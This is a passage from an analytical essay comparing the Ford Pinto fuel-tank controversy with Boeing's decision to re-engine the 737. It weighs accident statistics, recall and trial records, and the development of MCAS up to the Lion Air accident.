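Schwartz used federal accident records and vehicle registrations to compare the Pinto with six other small cars. *The Ford Pinto* (2016), a post on a car-history blog, reproduces Schwartz's table. Danley's *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), a paper on legal and moral blame in the case, explains that the figures are deaths per million cars in operation. The figures cover crashes of every kind.

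| Car | 1975 | 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| AMC Gremlin | 274 | 315 |
| Chevrolet Vega | 288 | 310 |
| Datsun 510 | 294 | 340 |
| Ford Pinto | 298 | 322 |
| Toyota Corolla | 333 | 293 |
| Volkswagen Beetle | 378 | 370 |
| Datsun 1200/210 | 392 | 418 |

The Pinto had the fourth-lowest rate of the seven in both years. Some writers have misread these rates as numbers of deaths. The trade publication WardsAuto gave a figure of 310 fatalities a year when it corrected an earlier remark about exploding Pintos. That figure is the average of the Pinto's two rates. With around two million Pintos on the road, the actual number of deaths was closer to 600 a year.

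The Pinto's rate of fatal accidents involving fire also looks ordinary. *Polishing up the Pinto* cites a trial exhibit that put the yearly rate at 7.0 per million Pintos, 7.3 per million small cars and 6.8 per million vehicles of all kinds. The Pinto's rate was the same as the Vega's, lower than Volkswagen's and Datsun's, and higher than Toyota's and the Dodge Colt's.

Neither comparison is a good test of the fuel tank, because most fatal crashes involve no fire and most fatal fires do not follow a rear-end collision. The overall rates also depend on who drove each model, how far they drove and how old the cars were.

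### Deaths in rear-end fires

NHTSA knew of 38 rear-end collisions up to mid-1977 in which a Pinto had leaked fuel or caught fire. In these collisions, 27 people died and 24 survived with burns. The agency did not establish how many of the 27 would have lived if the fuel had stayed in the tank. Some of the collisions may have been too fast for any fuel system of the time to withstand, and some people may have died from the impact rather than the fire.

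The count, which was based on cases that Ford and others had reported, could also have missed deaths. It can be checked against a federal database that began recording fatal accidents systematically in January 1975. The database lists 17 deaths in Pinto rear-end fires by the middle of 1977. Production figures suggest that Pintos spent about 5.6 million car-years on the road in that period (one car-year is one car on the road for one year), compared with about 4 million before 1975. At the same death rate, roughly 12 people would have died in the earlier period, for a total of 29. NHTSA's 27 therefore looks about right as a count of people who died in such fires, and Dowie's 500 far too high.

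The Pinto's record on rear-end fires was nevertheless worse than average. A Ford analysis covering 1975 to 1980, which Schwartz discussed, gave 2.74 deaths a year per million Pintos and 2.24 per million other small cars. (*Polishing up the Pinto* gives the unit as million miles, which must be a mistake because it would mean tens of thousands of deaths a year.) The Pinto's rate was 22 per cent higher, which comes to about one extra death a year among two million cars.

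Schwartz warned against relying much on this comparison. The Beetle had its engine, not its fuel tank, at the back, which lowered the average for the other cars and made the Pinto look worse. But the later Pintos in the sample had improved fuel systems, which made the original design look better than it was.

Other small cars may also be the wrong comparison, because Ford's duty was to make a reasonably safe car and its rivals' fuel tanks could have been poor as well. NHTSA found that a stricter rear-impact standard, phased in from 2007, had cut fires after crashes by 50 to 60 per cent. That finding involved modern cars and a much harsher test, so it is only a rough guide to the Pinto. But if better engineering had halved the Pinto's rear-fire deaths, about 14 of the people who died by mid-1977 would have lived.

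### Why Ford's recall office did not act

Ford staff began receiving reports of burned Pintos in 1973. Dennis Gioia, the company's recall coordinator, later became an academic and described his part in the case in *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (1992). He had taken over about 100 active recall campaigns, roughly half of them about safety, and relied on standard procedures to get through them. To justify a recall, his office looked for either a large number of failures or a clear link to a design defect.

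The Pinto reports met neither test, because there were very few of them and a burned-out car left little evidence of what had failed first. Gioia saw one of the wrecks and called a meeting, where his group voted unanimously against a recall. At that point nobody in the group knew about the crash tests or the cost-benefit memo.

When Gioia later learned of the crash tests, he called a second meeting. His colleagues still saw no defect, because the Pinto met Ford's internal standard, no federal rear-impact standard yet applied, and they thought any small, light car would crumple in such a collision. Ford had adopted its standard, a 20 mph hit from a moving barrier, for its 1973 cars, and deserved credit as the only manufacturer to do so. But this was a poor reason to leave alone the 830,000 or so Pintos of the first two model years, which Ford had built before the standard took effect. A finished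 Pinto had failed at 19.5 mph in December 1970.

Gioia's account is a recollection, and it is fairly forgiving about his failure to act. Still, it doesn't flatter him, and the procedure he describes would predictably miss a rare but deadly fault. It would also miss a fault that every car had, because his colleagues took "defect" to mean something that had gone wrong with the design, and the Pinto was performing as they expected.

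His story supports Lee and Ermann, who explain the Pinto as a product of departmental routine. They argue that Ford's engineers shared an industry-wide assumption that small cars would protect people less well in a crash. This explanation fits the recall office better than it fits the memo of October 1971, which records a decision by Ford, even if routine shaped it, to make no further improvements until the law required them.

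### NHTSA's tests and the recall

In April 1974 the Center for Auto Safety asked NHTSA to recall the Pinto, citing attorneys' reports of three deaths and four serious injuries. NHTSA thought this was too little evidence for an investigation. Three years later Mother Jones printed a coupon for readers to send to the agency, and Dowie held a press conference in Washington with the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. NHTSA opened an investigation within days.

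The agency's engineers chose harsh test conditions. Instead of the usual moving barrier, they used a large, rigid car and weighted its nose so that it would slide under the Pinto and strike the tank. They left its headlights on as an ignition source and filled the tanks with petrol rather than the nonflammable fluid normally used in such tests. Two 1972 Pintos burst into flames. In another test, at about 30 mph, a 1976 Pinto lost all its fuel in less than a minute.

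In May 1978 NHTSA told Ford it had found a safety defect in the 1971 to 1976 cars. Ford disagreed, but on 9 June, shortly before a public hearing, it announced the recall, saying it wanted to end public concern. Dealers fitted a longer filler pipe, a better seal and a polyethylene shield in front of the tank. The recall excluded the estate car.

A worst-case test is a reasonable way to find out whether a car can catch fire at a moderate speed. It can't show that the Pinto was worse than its rivals unless they take the same test, and NHTSA's report did not compare the Pinto's record with theirs. Lee Strickland, the engineer in charge, later accepted that most small cars of the time would have failed, and compared their makers to shoplifters who had not been caught. *Polishing up the Pinto* reports that the Vega, a close rival, passed rear-impact fuel tests that the Pinto failed, which is some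 evidence that the Pinto was worse than the Vega.

Publicity clearly affected which faults got attention. A transmission fault also led to 27 deaths in Pintos and 180 in other Fords, but never caused a comparable scandal. Given the relative risks, this uneven attention was unfair to Ford, but that hardly excuses the fuel tank.

### The Indiana trial

On 10 August 1978, two months after Ford announced the recall, a van hit a 1973 Pinto from behind in northern Indiana and three teenage girls died in the fire. The driver had stopped to pick up the fuel cap, which she had left on top of the car. Dealers did not yet have the recall parts, and Ford did not send the family a recall notice until 1979. A grand jury indicted Ford on three counts of reckless homicide, the first time an American company had faced a homicide charge over a defective product.

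The charge against Ford was narrower than the publicity suggested. Indiana had passed its reckless-homicide law only in 1977, so prosecutors could not charge Ford with designing the car recklessly years earlier. They had to prove that Ford had been reckless afterwards in failing to warn owners or repair their cars. The law professor Richard Epstein wrote in 1980 that publicity before the trial had accused Ford of hurrying the Pinto to market to meet Iacocca's limits on weight and price. Because of local prejudice, Ford persuaded the court to move the trial fifty miles to Winamac.

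Ford spent about $1 million on its defence, while the prosecutor had about $20,000 and relied on volunteers. Ford showed the jury films in which similar vans hit a Vega, a Gremlin, a Dodge Colt and a Toyota Corolla and did much the same damage as in the fatal crash. A former head of NHTSA testified that the Pinto was as safe as other cars in its class. According to the Center for Auto Safety, the judge excluded NHTSA's crash tests but admitted Ford's.

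The jury acquitted Ford on 13 March 1980. The narrow charge and the excluded tests make the verdict weak evidence that the fuel system was sound. The car also differed from the one in the Grimshaw case, because Ford had added lengthwise side members for 1973. Ford's films are more useful than the verdict, since they suggest that some collisions would have overwhelmed any small car of the period. But Ford's lawyers chose the conditions for the filmed tests, much as NHTSA's engineers had chosen the conditions for their own tests.

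### An average car with a poor fuel system

A car can have an average safety record and still have a serious defect. About 300 people a year died for every million Pintos on the road, and about three of them died in rear-end fires. If the tank had been twice as dangerous, the total would have risen to only about 303, a much smaller change than the 24 by which the Pinto's overall rate changed between 1975 and 1976. A table of total deaths is therefore good evidence against calling the whole car a death trap, but it is almost no help in judging the tank.

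Ford's method of weighing costs against lives gives a more useful answer when applied to the Pinto's tank. If each car lasted ten years and the rate of three deaths per million cars a year held throughout, preventing all of those deaths would have been worth about $6.00 a car at NHTSA's value for a life. Preventing the burns as well, at the 24 burns per 27 deaths that NHTSA found, would have raised this to about $7.80. On those values, the $15.30 package of structural changes would not have been worth its cost, but the $2.35 shield would have been if it prevented at least about 30 per cent of the harm.

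These rough estimates depend on the same doubtful input as Ford's memo. If there were ten burns for each death, the benefit would rise to about $26 a car and the whole package would be worthwhile. A higher value for a life would also change the result. Ford had little excuse for leaving out the shield whichever figures are used, but the case for rebuilding the back of the car is weaker than the court's list of cheap parts makes it look.

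### What is left for catch-up pressure to explain

The American subcompacts rushed into production to catch up with the imports had lower average death rates than the four imports in Schwartz's table. The Gremlin, Vega and Pinto averaged 287 deaths per million cars in 1975 and 316 in 1976, while the imports averaged 349 and 355. The comparison is crude, partly because many of the Beetles were older cars, but it does not support the idea that catching up made small cars more dangerous in general.

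The Vega weakens the argument that catch-up pressure explains the Pinto's fuel system in particular. General Motors faced the same imports as Ford and put the Vega on sale a day before the Pinto, yet the Vega did better in rear-impact fuel tests. Competition from Volkswagen and Japanese carmakers therefore did not force a company to build a fuel tank as vulnerable as the Pinto's. Ford may have hurried more than General Motors, but showing that would require comparing the two companies' schedules.

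Schwartz also found documents suggesting that Ford first planned to put the tank above the axle and changed the plan because of the hatchback. If so, Ford moved the tank to suit the body style, and the launch date had little to do with it. Ford may have wanted a hatchback partly because it was eager to match the imports, but that link between competition and the tank's position is much less direct than in the usual story, in which engineers ran out of time.

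It isn't clear that Ford's rush into the market increased deaths overall. Many Pinto buyers would otherwise have bought an import such as the Beetle. In 1975 the Beetle had 80 more deaths per million cars than the Pinto, a difference more than 25 times the Pinto's rate of deaths in rear-end fires. Differences in drivers and in the age of the cars could explain much of that gap. But even if the Pinto was the safer car, Ford could have sold it with a shield in front of the tank.

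## Boeing's 2011 decision to put new engines on the 737

Boeing's managers discussed their plans in public, so a rival's effect on those plans is easier to trace than it was at Ford. When Airbus launched the A320neo, Boeing wanted to replace the 737 with an entirely new aircraft. Within nine months, it had committed to putting new engines on the existing 737 instead.

### Nine months of changing plans

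Airbus launched the A320neo on 1 December 2010, with a budget of just over €1 billion ($1.3 billion) and first deliveries due in spring 2016. The Reuters report *Airbus in $1.3 billion revamp to boost A320 sales* (Hepher, 2010) described the launch as a blow against newcomers in Canada, China and Russia; Boeing was not the main target. Airbus hoped to keep the A320 selling until about 2025, when it thought the technology for an all-new aircraft would be ready.

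Boeing saw little need to respond to the Airbus launch. AIN (2010), an aviation trade publication, reported that Boeing's finance chief, James Bell, had told analysts that summer that new engines would improve the 737's efficiency by less than 10 per cent, although the engine makers were advertising 15 or 16 per cent. Shortly after the launch, James Albaugh, the head of Boeing's airliner division, said he still saw no "compelling reason" to re-engine. On 14 January 2011 he told employees that it was "really hard to come up with a compelling business case". In February the chief executive, Jim McNerney, said that "our current bias is to not re-engine", according to The Air Current (2019), an aviation news site.

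Others thought Boeing had less time than that. In November, the analyst Richard Aboulafia had written that Boeing could get by for a few years by discounting the 737 Next Generation (737 NG), the version then on sale. A month later, after the Airbus launch, Aboulafia (2010) judged in *December 2010 Letter* that Boeing would have to act faster than it would like. Southwest Airlines, the 737's biggest customer, was openly demanding something new. By March, Bell was telling investors that Boeing might re-engine after all.

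American Airlines had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade. That spring its chief executive, Gerard Arpey, called McNerney to say that American was close to ordering hundreds of jets from Airbus, and that Boeing would have to move aggressively if it wanted the business. This account comes from *Race that set Boeing on crash course*, a New York Times investigation by Gelles, Kitroeff and colleagues (2019) that relied partly on unnamed sources. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that the call changed Boeing's plans, but its account of the call comes from the same investigation, so it does not independently confirm what was said.

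Boeing's public statements don't show such a sudden turn. On 20 June, at the Paris Air Show, Boeing said it was still weighing a re-engined 737 for about 2017 against a new aircraft by 2020 that would be 20 per cent more fuel-efficient than its predecessor (Boeing, 2011). Albaugh expected a decision by the end of the year, and McNerney thought it might take until early 2012, according to Fox Business' *Boeing says may have decision on 737 by end of year*. Boeing may have been concealing its plans during a negotiation, or it may have been undecided and under growing pressure from more than one customer, since Airbus had sold 1,029 neos by the end of the show.

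On 20 July American announced an order for 460 aircraft. It ordered 260 from Airbus, including 130 neos, and 200 from Boeing. Half of the Boeing aircraft were re-engined 737s, which Boeing's board had not yet approved. The two manufacturers also supplied about $13 billion of financing for the first 230 deliveries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *American Airlines orders 460 planes from Boeing, Airbus* (2011).

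The board approved the aircraft on 30 August. Boeing (2011) announced commitments for 496 from five airlines and promised that the new 737 would burn 16 per cent less fuel than the existing A320 and 4 per cent less than the neo. Both figures can be true only if the neo burned 12.5 per cent less than the existing A320, not the 15 per cent less that Airbus advertised. At 15 per cent, the MAX's advantage over the neo would have been about 1 per cent. The MAX eventually burned about 14 per cent less than the 737 NG, helped by new winglets and a reshaped tail, so Bell had been too pessimistic about re-engining.

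### Why Boeing gave up the new aircraft

Aboulafia estimated that a new aircraft would cost $10 billion and a re-engined one $3 billion, which makes the choice look like a question of money. Bell's estimates in July 2011 showed an even wider gap. He expected a new programme to cost $10 billion to $12 billion and the airframe work for a re-engined 737 to cost 10 to 15 per cent of that, or $1 billion to $1.8 billion. The MAX may actually have cost closer to $4 billion.

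But Boeing could probably have paid to develop a new airliner over time. It spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks between 2013 and 2019, several times the estimated development cost. Its managers could not have counted on that cash in 2011, but they did not need to choose the MAX to avoid bankruptcy.

Time was the harder constraint. Explaining the decision in July, Albaugh said that the technology for a new aircraft was ready but that the "production system is not understood", and that customers wanted certainty about deliveries, FlightGlobal reported. Boeing planned to build 42 737s a month by 2014, and a replacement would eventually need to reach a similar rate with new suppliers and methods. Analysts now expected the replacement to slip from 2019 to around 2025, according to Australian Aviation's *Boeing to re-engine 737, pushes new narrowbody back* (2011).

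That delay would have left Boeing without a direct competitor to the neo for about four years if the new aircraft arrived in 2020, or nine years if it arrived in 2025. With the MAX, the gap was little more than one year. Boeing would have had the production problem even if Airbus had done nothing, but without the neo it could have taken the extra years to solve it.

Boeing had no 737 replacement closer to completion mainly because of the 787 Dreamliner. According to AirInsight, an aviation consultancy, Boeing had a strategy called Yellowstone, under which it planned to put the 787 into service in 2008, a 737 replacement in 2013 or 2014, and a 777 replacement several years later. If Boeing had kept to that plan, the 737's successor would have been in service before the A320neo. But in the summer of 2011 Boeing had still not delivered a 787, and it also wanted to develop a longer 787 and improve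 the 777.

In 2011, Boeing's managers knew that their last new aircraft, the 787, was three years late and billions of dollars over budget. They had good reason to doubt any promise of another new aircraft by 2020. Accounts of the decision often cite the 787's production losses, which had reached more than $26 billion by January 2015, but most of those losses came after 2011 and so can't explain the choice.

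### Why airlines wanted the same aircraft again

An airline replaces its fleet over many years, so it has to fly old and new aircraft side by side. If the same pilots can fly both, any of them can cover for a sick colleague or take over when the airline swaps one aircraft for another. If the new aircraft needs a separate qualification, the airline has two smaller groups of pilots who can't fill in for each other, and it must keep more people in reserve. The same problem applies to mechanics and spare parts. *Boeing 737 MAX* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) notes that redesigning the 737 also offered quicker approval and less pilot training.

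Boeing also had its own reasons to keep the MAX close to the 737 NG. An airline with hundreds of 737s had a strong incentive to buy more, but if a new Boeing aircraft meant retraining pilots and restocking spare parts anyway, switching to Airbus would cost little extra. The Air Current argues that a new aircraft risked freeing Boeing's most loyal customers to switch. Boeing later promised that pilots moving between the NG and the MAX would need no simulator training.

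It is less clear how much airlines valued similarity to the existing 737 in 2011. Southwest flew 737s almost exclusively, so it had as much to gain from continuity as any airline, yet it was among those pressing Boeing for a new aircraft. Fuel was expensive, and an airline might well have accepted some retraining in return for a 20 per cent fuel saving if Boeing could have delivered the aircraft on time.

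### Where the larger engines had to go

A modern jet engine gets much of its efficiency from a large front fan, which pushes a lot of air around the engine's core instead of through it. The 737 NG's fan was 61 inches across. Boeing chose a 68-inch fan for the MAX, with about 24 per cent more area and a larger casing.

The A320 stood high enough to take such engines fairly easily, an advantage that Aboulafia (2010) pointed out in *November 2010 Letter*, before the neo's launch. The 737 had been short of ground clearance for decades. When Boeing first re-engined it in the early 1980s, Baer and Schuehle (1982), in *Re-engining the 737*, called the combination of low ground clearance and wider engines "a unique design problem". That version needed engines mounted close to the wing, a new slat on the wing's front edge and a wider tailplane. The manufacturers also made the fan smaller and flattened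 the bottom of the engine casing to keep it off the runway.

Lengthening the main landing gear to raise the whole aircraft would have been a major job. Boeing instead lengthened only the nose gear, by about eight inches, according to AVweb's *737 MAX Engine Configuration Set*, and gained the rest of the clearance by moving the engines forward and up.

When an aircraft's nose is high, air striking the underside of the engine casings produces some lift. If that lift acts ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, it tends to raise the nose further. The strength of this effect is the lift multiplied by its distance from the centre of gravity. Both were greater on the MAX because its engine casings were larger and further forward. In some manoeuvres this increased the risk of a stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, so Boeing added MCAS to counter the effect.

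The A320neo's larger engines also affected its handling, and Airbus had to retune the flight controls. But the A320 already had computers between the pilot and the control surfaces. Airbus was therefore adjusting a system its pilots used all the time, whereas Boeing was adding a new automatic function to an aircraft that pilots expected to fly like earlier 737s.

In the January meeting, Albaugh had predicted something like this for the A320, saying that new engines would be "a design change that will ripple through the airplane". The 737 had less room for new engines, so his warning applied at least as well to Boeing's own design.

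### Whether Boeing rushed the decision

Boeing had studied re-engining well before Arpey's call. While Airbus was still considering the neo, Boeing marketing executive Randy Tinseth told FlightGlobal that a feasibility study had shown new engines on the 737 "will work", with a lot of effort. Later, but before Boeing had chosen an engine, FlightGlobal described a wind-tunnel model of a re-engined 737. Its engines sat further forward and tighter to the wing, and its nose gear was about eight inches longer. Boeing eventually built the MAX that way. Boeing had also discussed the proposed 2017 delivery date at the Paris Air Show, before American's order.

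Boeing therefore did not invent the MAX in a few panicky weeks, but its wind-tunnel work was far from a finished design. When American placed its order, Boeing still had to work out what changes the larger fan would require. It was promising customers a precise fuel saving before it had chosen the fan's size. At the August launch, it had not decided between 66 and 68 inches and thought that neither would need a longer nose gear, according to CAPA's *Boeing launches 737 MAX with 496 commitments* (2011).

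*Boeing did not rush 737 MAX design* (Thomas, 2019) points out that the MAX took about four and a half years from launch to first flight, longer than the all-new 747 took in the 1960s. The Airbus A320neo is a better comparison, since Airbus was also putting new engines on an existing plane at the same time.

| | A320neo | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 1 December 2010 | 30 August 2011 |
| First flight | 25 September 2014 (46 months) | 29 January 2016 (53 months) |
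| Entry into service | 25 January 2016 (62 months) | 22 May 2017 (69 months) |

Boeing took seven months longer than Airbus to reach each stage. This is evidence against the claim that Boeing set an impossible schedule for the whole programme. However, the 737 needed more modification, and a programme of normal length can still have frantic periods.

American's order shortened the time Boeing had to choose. Boeing decided in July, though it had expected to decide between December and early 2012. With those extra months, it might have found a way to build the new aircraft sooner or persuaded some customers to wait. But if it had still chosen to re-engine the 737, the aircraft would have sat just as low to the ground and the engines would have gone in much the same place, so the delay would have done little to change how the aircraft pitched.

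The decision to re-engine the 737 gave Boeing's engineers an awkward handling problem and a strong commercial reason to solve it without making the aircraft feel different to pilots. They still had several years to design a safe solution, so the decision did not by itself make the MAX unsafe.

The evidence that a rival changed the company's plans is much stronger for the 737 MAX than for the Pinto. Boeing had repeatedly said it preferred a new aircraft, but it gave up that plan as Airbus collected orders for the A320neo. Without the neo, Boeing would probably have kept selling the 737 NG until a replacement was ready.

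### Orders and deliveries to 2026

The MAX kept Boeing in the market but did not catch the neo. The totals to October 2026 are:

| | Ordered | Delivered | Still to deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| A320neo family | 12,492 | 4,855 | 7,637 |
| 737 MAX | 7,500 | 2,515 | 4,985 |

Airbus has won about 62 per cent of the two families' combined orders and made 66 per cent of the deliveries. The crashes do not explain most of that lead, because Airbus's share was already almost as large in 2019. Airbus's nine-month head start and the A320's room for larger engines probably helped.

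Airlines had placed about 5,000 net orders for the MAX by the end of 2018. Over the next two years cancellations exceeded new orders by 665, but Boeing has since added more than 3,000. American, whose order prompted Boeing's final decision, has now bought 218, more than twice its original commitment.

By that measure, Boeing's managers judged their customers correctly in 2011. Aboulafia estimated that re-engining cost about $7 billion less than developing a new aircraft, but by January 2020 the two crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion.

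## How MCAS changed during development and caused two crashes

The re-engined 737 handled badly in a manoeuvre that airline pilots almost never fly. To get an aircraft approved, a manufacturer must demonstrate a wind-up turn, in which the pilot keeps tightening the turn and the wing meets the air at an increasingly steep angle. The control column should resist the pilot smoothly, but on the MAX it slackened at high speed, which the FAA does not allow. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing's engineers first considered attaching small metal vanes to the wings, but these did not solve the problem, so they turned to software. MCAS was therefore designed to meet a real requirement, and the committee does not suggest that Boeing chose software because it was quicker or cheaper.

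### How MCAS worked

The horizontal stabilizer is the small wing at an aircraft's tail. Tilting it raises or lowers the nose. Pilots call this trimming and normally do it with thumb switches. For quicker movements, they pull or push the control column, which moves the elevators, hinged surfaces on the back of the stabilizer. The stabilizer is more powerful than the elevators, so if it tilts far enough in the nose-down direction, a pilot may be unable to hold the nose up even by pulling hard on the column.

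In the version that went into service, MCAS worked as a loop:

1. A flight computer read the angle of attack from one of the aircraft's two sensors. It used the left sensor on one flight and the right on the next.
2. If the angle was too high, the wing flaps were up and the autopilot was off, the computer tilted the stabilizer to lower the nose, by up to 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds.
3. If the pilot pressed the thumb switches, MCAS stopped.
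4. About five seconds after the pilot let go, the computer checked the angle again. If it was still too high, MCAS began a new movement.

MCAS works when the angle-of-attack sensor is accurate, because lowering the nose reduces the angle and the computer stops pushing it down. A broken sensor can keep giving a high reading however far the nose drops. When the pilot corrects the movement, the system resets and can activate again, and nothing limits how far the stabilizer can move over several activations.

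Pilots could stop MCAS for good with two cut-out switches between their seats, which disconnected the trim motor. They then had to turn a wheel by hand to move the stabilizer. Extending the flaps also stopped MCAS. Pulling back on the column could halt unwanted trim on earlier 737s, but it did not stop MCAS, because the system had to work in wind-up turns, when the pilot would already be pulling back.

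Boeing had already built an MCAS with more safeguards for the KC-46, an air force tanker based on the 767. That system compared two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation and had less power over it. Pilots could override the system by pulling back on the control column.

### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

The first MAX version of MCAS activated only when the plane had both a high angle of attack and a high G-force, the extra load that people feel in a tight turn. It could move the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees. An airline flight would rarely meet both conditions, and a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor could not activate the system alone.

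Boeing's test pilots then found that the MAX also handled poorly when it approached a stall at lower speeds. A low-speed stall involves little extra G-force, so the engineers had to remove the high G-force requirement for MCAS to help. This left MCAS dependent on the angle-of-attack reading alone.

The larger movement also had a sound reason. The force from a stabilizer grows roughly with the square of airspeed, so at half the speed the stabilizer must tilt about four times as far to have the same effect. The movement increased from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, a factor of 4.2. But the new version could also act during an ordinary climb after take-off, when a false reading would leave the pilots little height to recover.

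Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved the change on 30 March 2016, two months after the aircraft's first flight and a year before certification. Reshaping the wing or tail at that stage would have been slow and expensive, so the schedule may well have made software more attractive. That is an inference from the timing. The records the committee published give a technical reason for the change, and none shows a manager choosing it to protect the delivery date.

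There is much more direct evidence that cost influenced how Boeing described MCAS. In 2013, employees recorded that "every new buzzword" cost Boeing and the airlines money because manuals and training had to change. They agreed to keep using the name MCAS inside the company but to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system that also moved the stabilizer. Hours after the 2016 redesign, Boeing got the FAA's permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

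### The pilot who took more than ten seconds

Engineers decide how much protection a system needs by asking how bad its failure would be. The usual scale for airliners is as follows.

| Class | Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable chance per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Smaller safety margins and more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million |
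| Catastrophic | Many deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

Certification rules prohibit designs in which a single fault can cause a catastrophic failure. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation below catastrophic, as "hazardous" in a wind-up turn and only "major" in normal flight. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor.

The rating depended on how quickly pilots would react. In an email of 1 November 2012, a Boeing engineer described simulator sessions in which the stabilizer ran away during a wind-up turn. One test pilot, helped by good teamwork, dealt with it in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds to reach the cut-out switches and judged the outcome catastrophic. The engineer asked whether trained pilots would react fast enough to justify the hazardous rating, or whether Boeing should "step up to catastrophic" because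 some would not.

Boeing kept the lower rating. In its internal document on MCAS, it explained that the failure was hazardous "with pilot training to recognize the runaway" and with teamwork, but it also recorded that a reaction of more than ten seconds had been catastrophic. Boeing issued six editions of the document, with nearly identical wording, between July 2015 and June 2018. At least four employees who did approval work on the FAA's behalf wrote, checked or received them, but the House committee found no evidence that any of the four passed the ten-second result on.

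We cannot estimate from one slow reaction in a simulator how often airline pilots would fail. The test also differed from the later crashes in that it involved an extreme turn and a stabilizer that kept moving until the pilot intervened. But the pilot was a professional test pilot, and he did not face the alarms that a broken sensor sets off. The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, found in 2019 that Boeing had never tested how those alarms would affect pilots' response to MCAS.

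In the flight data from the Lion Air crash, MCAS moved the stabilizer by about a quarter of a degree each second. At that rate, a pilot who reacted in four seconds would have had about one degree to undo, while one who took ten seconds would have had the full 2.5 degrees.

The 2016 redesign was an obvious time to reconsider all this, but Boeing did so only in part. It updated its internal document to include the larger movement, and its pilots flew the new version. The reaction-time finding was still based on wind-up turns, though MCAS could now switch on in much more ordinary flight. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed function. Boeing replied that it had repeatedly told the FAA about the change and that FAA staff had watched it in flight tests. Both accounts can be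 true, because the FAA's review was so fragmented that people could know about the new version without reassessing its dangers.

No published record shows anyone at Boeing keeping the hazardous rating to save money or time. A catastrophic rating would have required Boeing to redesign MCAS, so the company had a reason not to examine the rating closely, but engineers who trusted the four-second assumption could also have chosen the hazardous rating in good faith. Teal told the committee's staff that when he approved MCAS, he did not know about the slow reaction, that MCAS used one sensor, or that it could activate repeatedly.

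### Questions about the single sensor

On 17 December 2015, three months before the redesign, a Boeing engineer who represented the FAA inside the company asked colleagues whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures" or made some check. MCAS went into service without such a check.

Engineers discussed the subject again the following June, after a test pilot found MCAS undoing his attempts to trim the aircraft at low speed. One asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty, and a colleague wrongly answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another engineer asked whether the repeated activation was a safety matter. He or she was told that it probably wasn't, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", as the Lion Air pilots later did.

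Engineers and pilots met on 22 June 2016 and raised the angle at which MCAS would switch on in the condition the test pilot had encountered, calling this an "easy fix". They also discussed a sensor stuck at a high reading, but concluded that other systems would react to the fault and that MCAS would have a small effect in comparison. They saw no need for a redesign or more flight tests. Boeing later told the FAA that its experts had considered repeated activations no worse than a single one, but their reasoning appeared only in an email about the meeting, not in the formal certification records.

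That conclusion holds only if the pilot fully reverses each movement before the next begins. Otherwise, two activations can produce as much as five degrees of movement. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after two uncorrected activations.

Boeing also had good reason to expect sensors to fail, because they stick out from the fuselage where birds and airport equipment can hit them. The House committee cites Bloomberg's count of at least 140 cases of sensor damage on American aircraft since the early 1990s.

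Comparing the two sensors would have taken some extra software and testing, but no new parts. The emails suggest that the engineers made a technical mistake by underestimating the failure and expecting pilots to deal with it.

Cost may have indirectly influenced the choice of one sensor. If the computer had compared the sensors and switched MCAS off when they disagreed, Boeing might have had to warn the pilots and teach them what the warning meant. In May 2013 Teal had listed the effects of adding MCAS among the threats to his pilot training target. No document connects that concern to the choice, but it would have discouraged anyone from proposing a more elaborate system.

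There is similar uncertainty about a warning light. A November 2012 design memo included a light to show when MCAS had failed to work, but Boeing dropped it. Boeing's chief engineer for airliners later explained that an existing Speed Trim light did the same job. The MCAS light would not have warned of a false activation, but it would at least have told pilots that MCAS existed.

### The warning that most of the fleet lacked

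Boeing had promised MAX pilots an alert that would appear if the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than ten seconds. The alert had been standard on the 737 since 2006, but on the MAX it worked only if the airline had bought an optional dial showing the angle. Fewer than 20 per cent of the aircraft delivered before the first crash had the dial.

This began as a software error. In 2014 Boeing told its supplier, Rockwell Collins, that the alert should not depend on the dial, and early the next year Collins delivered software that worked this way. Boeing then noticed that the alert could appear when a sensor was giving no valid reading. In July 2015 Collins fixed that by making the software check for the dial first, which disabled the alert on every aircraft without one. Boeing tested and accepted the fix, apparently without noticing this effect.

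Boeing's response to the error is harder to excuse than the error itself. It discovered the problem in August 2017, three months after the MAX entered service, and decided to put off fixing it until 2020, when it planned to release new software with a larger model, the MAX 10. It drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. In August 2018 it gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as working.

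Boeing argued that the alert was not needed for safety. The head of the FAA later agreed that safety rules did not require it, but said it had to work once Boeing had made it part of the approved design. Delaying a warning to avoid a separate software release is a modest safety shortcut. The evidence suggests that Boeing did this for convenience, and none of it concerns Airbus or the MAX's launch date, which had already passed.

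The alert could not have stopped MCAS, and pilots who had never heard of MCAS would not have learned about it from the alert. It might have been more useful to Lion Air's mechanics.

### Lion Air flight 610

The Lion Air aircraft was less than three months old. Its captain's speed and altitude displays had been failing on and off for several days when an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on 28 October 2018. The replacement, a refurbished part, read 21 degrees too high, and the error went undetected. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, says the recommended test equipment was not available in Denpasar, so the engineer used a permitted alternative but did not record the readings. He gave investigators a photograph of the captain's display that he said he had taken after the repair, but the display showed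 a time before the new part had arrived.

That evening another crew flew the aircraft to Jakarta. The captain's stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, ran throughout the flight, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots used the cut-out switches, carried on and landed safely.

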